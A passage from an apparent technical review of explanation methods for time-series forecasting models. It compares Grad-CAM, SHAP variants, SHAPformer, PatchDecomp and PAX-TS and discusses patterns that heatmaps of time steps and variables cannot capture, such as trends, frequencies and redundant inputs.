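| SHAP | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.581 |

Both methods score better than Grad-CAM when they use zeros as replacements, and worse when they use means or noise. Solís-Martín and colleagues report Grad-CAM scores only with zeros, because zeros gave the best results. They also don't report results for a random order. The study does show that this version of Grad-CAM carries some information about which inputs matter to the network. Selectivity fell at deeper layers, which is evidence against the usual advice to take the map from the last layer.

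### Dropping variables and retraining the forecaster

van Zyl, Ye and Naidoo (2024), in *Harnessing eXplainable artificial intelligence for feature selection in time series energy forecasting*, applied Grad-CAM to a true forecaster and used the result to choose its inputs. Their convolutional network predicts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours from 168 hours of 65 variables. Each variable passes through its own convolutional layers before dense layers combine them, so Grad-CAM can score every variable at every hour. They took the gradient of all 24 outputs together and averaged only the positive gradients. They then averaged the scores over many forecasts to rank the variables, did the same with SHAP, and retrained the network on fewer and fewer of the top-ranked ones, ten times for each set.

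Grad-CAM took 59 seconds to rank the variables, and SHAP took 93 minutes. Dropping the lower half of either ranking made the forecasts more accurate, and the best results came from the top ten variables. SHAP's selections generally gave lower errors and more consistent results with 10 to 33 variables, but Grad-CAM's were better with only three or five. Grad-CAM therefore worked as a fast way to shorten a list of inputs.

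Better accuracy after dropping variables does not show that the map was faithful. Each retrained network is a new model, as Turbé and colleagues point out about ROAR, and it may use its inputs differently from the original network that Grad-CAM explained. Removing useless variables can improve accuracy however they were identified, even by a method that never looks at the network, such as ranking variables by their correlation with demand. A faithful map can also fail this test. If the original network wrongly relied on a useless variable, the map would rank that variable high, and keeping it would hurt the new forecasts.

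Grad-CAM ranked the calendar year second of the 65 variables, but including it added little accuracy and made the results less stable. The network may have relied on the year, since demand in Panama grows from year to year, in which case the high rank was faithful. But the rank could also come from Grad-CAM multiplying by feature values. The test data are all from 2019, the last of the five years in the dataset. If the z-scores were computed over all five years, the year has a value of about 1.4 throughout nearly every test window, while most other variables move around zero. Retraining cannot separate the two explanations, but replacing the year in the original network and measuring the change in its forecasts would help.

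Other details suggest that the heatmap partly reflects the size of the inputs. Its highest scores for past demand fell on the day with the highest demand, and in early trials with unscaled data, the variables with the largest numbers scored highest. For a public holiday, when demand drops, Grad-CAM gave that day's holiday variables low scores, whereas SHAP ranked a holiday variable first. Van Zyl and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM missed the holiday because it counts only positive influences.

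### Grad-CAM++ on planted patterns

The most favorable result for the Grad-CAM family on time series comes from a test with planted answers. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) generated single-variable series with a square wave in a region that depended on the class, and trained a convolutional classifier to perfect accuracy. They measured how much of each heatmap's total score fell inside the informative region and how much of the region the heatmap missed. Grad-CAM++ came first on three datasets, slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. Replacing inputs with zeros came next, and plain gradients came last. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients, but it still gives each hidden feature one weight for all positions.

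This shows that both methods can find the right stretch of time in a simple classification task. The task doesn't test whether they can find the right variable, because it had only one. Turbé and colleagues' objection also applies. With two classes, a network could check only the region for class one and assign everything else to class two. A faithful heatmap for class two would then lie outside the region that counts as correct.

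On a fourth dataset, Frick and colleagues reversed the pattern so that the signal fell to zero in the informative region. Grad-CAM++ failed, as did the other methods that multiply by the input or by feature maps. Frick and colleagues explain that zero inputs produce zero feature maps, so the product is zero however much the region matters. Replacing inputs with zeros also failed, because the informative region was already zero. A deletion test that replaces inputs with zeros would have missed the error for the same reason.

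In z-scored data, zero is the average. If an interest rate returns to its average after months above it, a forecaster may respond strongly to the return even though the input values at that moment are close to zero. Hidden features that compare neighboring days or add a constant can still be active there, so Grad-CAM may still highlight the event. If it doesn't, a deletion test can detect the miss only if it replaces those values with something other than the average.

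## Patterns that a map of time steps and variables cannot show

A heatmap holds only one number for each variable and time step, but some of what a forecaster learns cannot be assigned to any single cell. A heatmap would miss these patterns even if every cell were correct and it passed every randomization and deletion test.

### Trends and frequencies

Take a forecaster that fits a straight line to the last four values and extends it by one step. With least squares, this works out to

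ŷ = −0.5x₁ + 0·x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1·x₄

For the window (1, 2, 3, 4), the forecast is 5 and the exact contributions are (−0.5, 0, 1.5, 4). A reader of this heatmap would conclude that the forecaster mostly repeats the latest value and ignores step two. The forecast also equals m + 2.5s, where m is the window's average and s is the slope of the line. Here m = 2.5 and s = 1, so the average and the slope each contribute half of the forecast. Step two affects both, but its effects cancel. Both breakdowns are exact, but only the second explains why the forecast is higher than every value in the window.

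Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested heatmaps on such patterns, using classifiers rather than forecasters. They ran ten experiments on single-variable series built from sine waves. In four, the class depended on a short pattern covering a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the waves, which affect the whole series. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP to several networks, and the heatmaps were no longer interpretable when the class depended on frequency, phase or amplitude.

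The networks had mostly learned these tasks. A convolutional network classified 96% of the series correctly by frequency, 96% by phase and almost 100% by amplitude. A plain LSTM classified only 52% correctly by phase, so its heatmaps for that task are weak evidence about the saliency methods. The study did not include Grad-CAM. An earlier workshop version, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), lists trends among the patterns that heatmaps miss, but none of the ten experiments in the journal article varies a trend.

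An uninterpretable heatmap may still be faithful. If a network measures a frequency, every part of the wave contributes, so a correct map has to spread importance across the whole wave. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) show this in *Time series saliency maps* with a hand-built network that separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One convolutional filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. After ReLU and global average pooling, each filter's average is the score for one class.

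When a network detects fast waves by filtering its input and averaging the positive values, integrated gradients highlight time points at regular intervals, which does not explain the decision. Grad-CAM would be exact on this network because pooling comes directly after the feature maps, but it would not explain the decision any better. For a 4 Hz wave, its heatmap would have four bumps per second, one for each positive half of the filtered wave. A network that averaged the positive values without filtering first would produce the same bumps, apart from a possible shift in time. The heatmap therefore cannot show that the network responds to fast waves and ignores slow ones.

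Kechris and colleagues instead compute attributions for the frequencies. Their method rewrites the window x as z = T(x), where T is a reversible transformation, such as the Fourier transform, and applies integrated gradients to z. For real-valued z, the score of component i is

(zᵢ − ẑᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ ds

where ẑ is the reference and the integral runs along the straight line from ẑ to z. The scores still add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. In the hand-built network, a wave's own frequency gets the whole score, which is a·b/π for a wave of amplitude a and a filter that multiplies that frequency by b. A frequency that the filter blocks has b = 0 and scores zero, so this map does reveal what the network responds to.

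The method was also tested on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. The gap is partly due to the signal, since a pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies and each of them extends over the whole window. The map also helped diagnose an error of 27 beats per minute in one recording, where the highest scores were for frequencies that did not come from the heart.

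Their forecasting example applies TimesFM, a pretrained transformer, to one series with an exponential trend and a seasonal cycle. They split the window into these two parts and attributed the forecast to each. One step ahead, the trend contributed 7.5 and the season −1.96, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the error grew from 0.2 to 2.14, mostly because the trend's contribution was 21% off, while the season's was 5% off. An ordinary heatmap scores time steps and variables, so it could not show that most of the error came from the trend. However, the user has to choose the transformation, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice produces clean-looking but misleading maps.

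*What about the Latent Space?* suggests two other remedies. One is to compute the suspected property first and train the model on it, so that the heatmap has a cell for it. The other is to look for a similar series that the network puts in the other class. If the two series differ by a shifted peak, the reader can see that phase matters.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose two input variables, a and b, are identical in all the data, and both equal 4 today. The table shows four forecasters that use them.

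| Forecaster | Forecast | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (a + b)/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5a − 4b | 4 | 20 | −16 |

The four forecasters make the same forecast on every day in the data, so comparing their errors cannot distinguish them. Each row of contributions is still correct for its own forecaster. Someone who trained the first would report that a matters and b does not, and someone who trained the second would report the reverse. Only the joint contribution of a and b, which is 4, is the same for all four.

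The forecaster that training produces can depend on chance. Because a and b are identical, gradient descent in a linear model changes their weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the weights never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. The heatmap then credits a more than twice as much as b because of the random starting values. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, removes this dependence on the starting values by favoring equal weights (0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0²), but the equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about a and b.

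Exchange-rate datasets often contain variables that carry nearly the same information. The study of the renminbi used both the euro's rate against the US dollar and the US dollar index, more than half of which is the euro. The two series are close to mirror images, so a network can learn about the dollar's general strength from either. One may be slightly more useful for prediction, but the network's choice between them will hardly affect the error. If the heatmap shows the euro in red and the index in blue, another training run could swap the colors. Imports and total trade overlap in the same way, since total trade includes imports.

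Time steps are redundant too. A network can read a monthly trade figure from any of about 20 identical daily cells, so which of them turns red is not evidence about timing. Exchange rates on consecutive days are nearly the same, so a forecaster can often shift weight between yesterday's rate and the day before's with little loss of accuracy.

A user can check for this by training the forecaster several times and comparing the heatmaps. They can also add up the signed scores of related inputs before interpreting them. Neither is possible with a single normalized map if ReLU has removed the negative scores. For 5a − 4b, where a and b are both 4, such a map would show a at full strength and b at zero, and the sum would be 20 instead of 4.

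### One variable that acts through another

One input can also drive another. Suppose interest rates move the dollar index, and a forecaster is given both but uses only the index. A correct heatmap gives interest rates a score of zero. An economist who reads the map may then conclude that interest rates carry no information about the forecast, even though they help determine the index.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a standard of faithfulness for such cases. It defines a graph for each trained forecaster, with an arrow from an input to a forecast value if the input still carries information about that value when one already knows all the other inputs and all the other forecast values. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" (a DAG is a graph of arrows without loops) if the graph it implies has the same conditional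 independences as the forecaster's own. The paper derives two conditions:

- Two models that agree on all inputs that can occur in the data must get the same scores.
- An input must score zero if it tells nothing more about the forecast once one knows the other inputs.

The experiments use a window of two steps, with an earlier value x₁ and a later value x₂ = δx₁ + noise. The model f₁ = βx₂ uses only the later value, and f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses both. A third model, f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), is tested on data without noise, so the term in brackets is always zero and f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁. By the paper's standard, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂. The table gives most of the results.

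| Method | x₁ under f₁ (should be 0) | x₁ under f₂ (should be above 0) | x₁ under f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradients | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
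| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace a removed input with a realistic value from a learned generator, and Dynamask replaces it with a blurred version of the series. The paper considers these three methods the most promising. But FIT and WinIT gave x₁ no importance under any model, which is automatically right in two of the three columns. A score of 0.01 counts as a success for Dynamask under f₂ but as an error for TS-MULE under f₁.

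The results under f₁ also contradict part of the paper's argument. According to its theorem, SHAP gives credit to an input that acts only through another, and the paper extends this argument to gradients. But KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all scored x₁ at zero, as expected, because x₁ does not appear in f₁. The proof does hold for scores that measure how much knowing x₁ alone tells us about the forecast. Such a score is proportional to |βδ| under f₁ and |βδ + γ| under f₂. With β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, both are 0.5, so the score cannot distinguish a model that does not use x₁ from one that subtracts it.

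Whether the nonzero scores under f₃ are errors depends on what an explanation is for. Changing x₁ alone does change the output of f₃, so a nonzero score correctly describes the function that the model computes. The paper calls it wrong because such a change never occurs in the data. The forecasters a and b in the earlier table raise the same question. Under the two conditions, a must score zero because it adds nothing once b is known, and b must score zero for the same reason. The map is then blank, even though the forecast depends only on a and b. The paper's noise-free example has this problem too, since x₁ and x₂ determine each other, but the paper draws an arrow only from x₂.

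The paper's proposed solution is an array with one number for each combination of input variable, forecast variable, past time step and future time step. For a single forecast value, this array has the same shape as an ordinary heatmap. It only links inputs to forecasts, so it cannot show the link from interest rates to the dollar index. Showing that would require links between inputs, which describe the data and not the forecaster. The paper does not say how to compute scores that meet both conditions.

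### SHAPformer

Some explanation methods designed for forecasters handle redundancy better. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAPformer, which predicts the next 168 hours from the previous 168. It treats each past day of the target series as one group of inputs and each other variable as its own group. In training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden, and the model hides a group by blocking attention to it. It thus learns to forecast from any subset of its inputs, without needing replacement values for the missing ones.

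A group's SHAP value is the change in the forecast when that group is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the groups. With the identical inputs a and b, a model trained this way should forecast 4 from a alone, from b alone and from both. If a is added first, it adds 4 to the forecast and b adds nothing, and if b is added first, the reverse happens. Each input therefore gets a value of 2, whatever the random starting values were. A reader still cannot tell from the equal scores that either input alone would have been enough.

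Hertel and colleagues tested the explanations on 10,000 artificial examples. The hourly values follow daily and weekly patterns and are also affected by holidays, the month and a multiplier. Two additional variables are pure noise. They used SHAP values of the process that generated the data as the correct answer. The table compares each variable's share of total importance with this answer, in percentage points. The last two columns come from real data on electricity demand in southwestern Germany, and instability is the standard deviation of the shares over five training runs.

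| Explanation | Forecaster explained | Error in importance (points) | Seconds per explanation | Instability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| WindowSHAP | Standard transformer | 5.41 | 3.54 | 0.40 |
| PermutationSHAP | Standard transformer | 7.98 | 484 | 0.75 |
| KernelSHAP | Standard transformer | 11.09 | 137 | 0.50 |
| Built-in weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.04 | 0.03 | 5.57 |

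SHAPformer came closest to the correct answer, although it underestimated the month's importance. The comparison favors SHAPformer in two ways. It uses SHAP values as the correct answer, which puts methods based on a different definition of importance at a disadvantage. The other methods also explain other forecasters, which may use the inputs differently from the process that generated the data. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation faithful to such a forecaster would count as an error.

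SHAPformer explains its forecasts with little loss of accuracy. Its root mean squared error on electricity demand was 265.9 megawatts, against 263.1 for the standard transformer, and its error on electricity prices was 8% lower than the standard transformer's. Training on the demand data took 3.5 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the standard transformer. The number of subsets doubles with each added group, from 8,192 for the 13 groups in the real data to 16,384 for the 14 in the artificial data. One explanation took 22 seconds on the artificial data.

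The demand data also contain a real case of redundancy, because past demand and the calendar both reveal the usual weekly pattern. SHAPformer relied most on past demand, while the standard transformer, according to the SHAP methods, relied more on the hour and the day of the week. The two forecasters' errors differ by about 1%, and Hertel and colleagues consider it reasonable for a forecaster to use either source. They argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to the data as well as to the model, because it learns to use every correlated input, whereas an ordinary model may use an arbitrary combination. This argument fits poorly with the instability figures, since SHAPformer's importance shares varied two to four times as much between training runs as the standard transformer's did.

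SHAPformer gives temperature a single score for the whole two weeks, so it cannot show whether the temperature on a particular day mattered. It also cannot explain an existing forecaster that was trained without hiding any inputs.

### PatchDecomp and PAX-TS

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) keeps the time axis. Its forecaster encodes each patch of each variable separately, combines the patches in a single attention layer, and then applies only linear steps. The part of the forecast these layers produce is therefore a sum with one term per patch. The tokens never mix before that sum, so each term belongs to a known stretch of a known variable, unlike a PatchTST token after several rounds of attention.

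The terms add up exactly, but they do not show what would happen if a patch changed. Suppose two patches have the values 4 and 2 and attention weights of 0.5 each, so they contribute 2 and 1. If a change in the first patch raises its weight to 0.8 and leaves its value at 4, the second patch's weight falls to 0.2, and the contributions become 3.2 and 0.4. The second patch's contribution falls by more than half because the first patch changed, and the map cannot show that influence.

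In an example from the Belgian electricity market, PatchDecomp based its forecast for the next 24 hours mainly on the last day of prices and on the expected demand and power generation for the day ahead. It emphasized roughly the same patches in all five training runs for each market. In all five markets that Tomioka and Yoshimura studied, replacing the top 5% to 15% of inputs with averages changed the forecasts more than replacing random patches did. They did not compare this with always replacing the latest patches, which matters because the last day of prices ranked so high.

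PatchDecomp's accuracy varies by dataset. It had the lowest mean squared error in two of the five markets, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer had the lowest in the other three. At a horizon of 192 steps, PatchDecomp's error was lower than PatchTST's on ETTh1 (0.383 vs. 0.415) but higher on ETTm1 (0.569 vs. 0.356). PatchDecomp also cannot score inputs that stay fixed over time, such as a product category.

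PAX-TS, by Kreuzer and colleagues, works on any trained forecaster because it only changes the inputs and reruns the model. It raises or lowers a time step by up to 10% and moves the neighboring steps by smaller amounts, so the altered window has a smooth bump instead of a spike. This makes the result depend less on how the forecaster divides its weight among neighboring steps. Because the change is a percentage, it cannot move a value of exactly zero, which is the average in z-scored data.

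PAX-TS can also alter the whole input window by shifting its average, making its swings larger or changing the slope of its trend. On daily sales transactions, each of these changes affected the highest value in iTransformer's forecast more than changing the highest value in the input did. With such changes, a user can answer the question about the straight-line forecaster that a map of time steps leaves open. PAX-TS tests only the properties that the user thinks of, so it cannot find an unknown pattern this way.

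For data with several variables, PAX-TS draws a graph of how strongly each input variable affects each variable's forecast. On ETTh1, iTransformer's forecasts for two variables depended more on a third variable than on their own past. PAX-TS builds the graph by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. When two variables are near-copies, such as the euro and the dollar index, this creates combinations that hardly ever occur. The graph would still correctly show how the forecaster splits its weight between the two, but a retrained forecaster might split it differently.

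On the benchmark's exchange-rate data, none of the six models did much better than the no-change forecast. An accurate explanation of the models' forecasts may therefore contain almost no information about currencies.

### What predicts a series and what moves it

As with the monthly trade figures, an input can help a forecaster without affecting the series. Past demand is such an input in the artificial data of Hertel and colleagues, and it ranks among the most important even in the correct attributions. The data generator draws a random daily pattern and uses it for both the past week and the week to be predicted, so past demand reveals the pattern but has no effect on later demand. Cutting consumption in the first week would lower the forecast but leave actual demand in the second week unchanged.

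The test that the July 2026 paper recommends for real data has the same limit. It changes one input, holds the others fixed and checks whether the forecast changes, so it intervenes on the forecaster and not on the real series.
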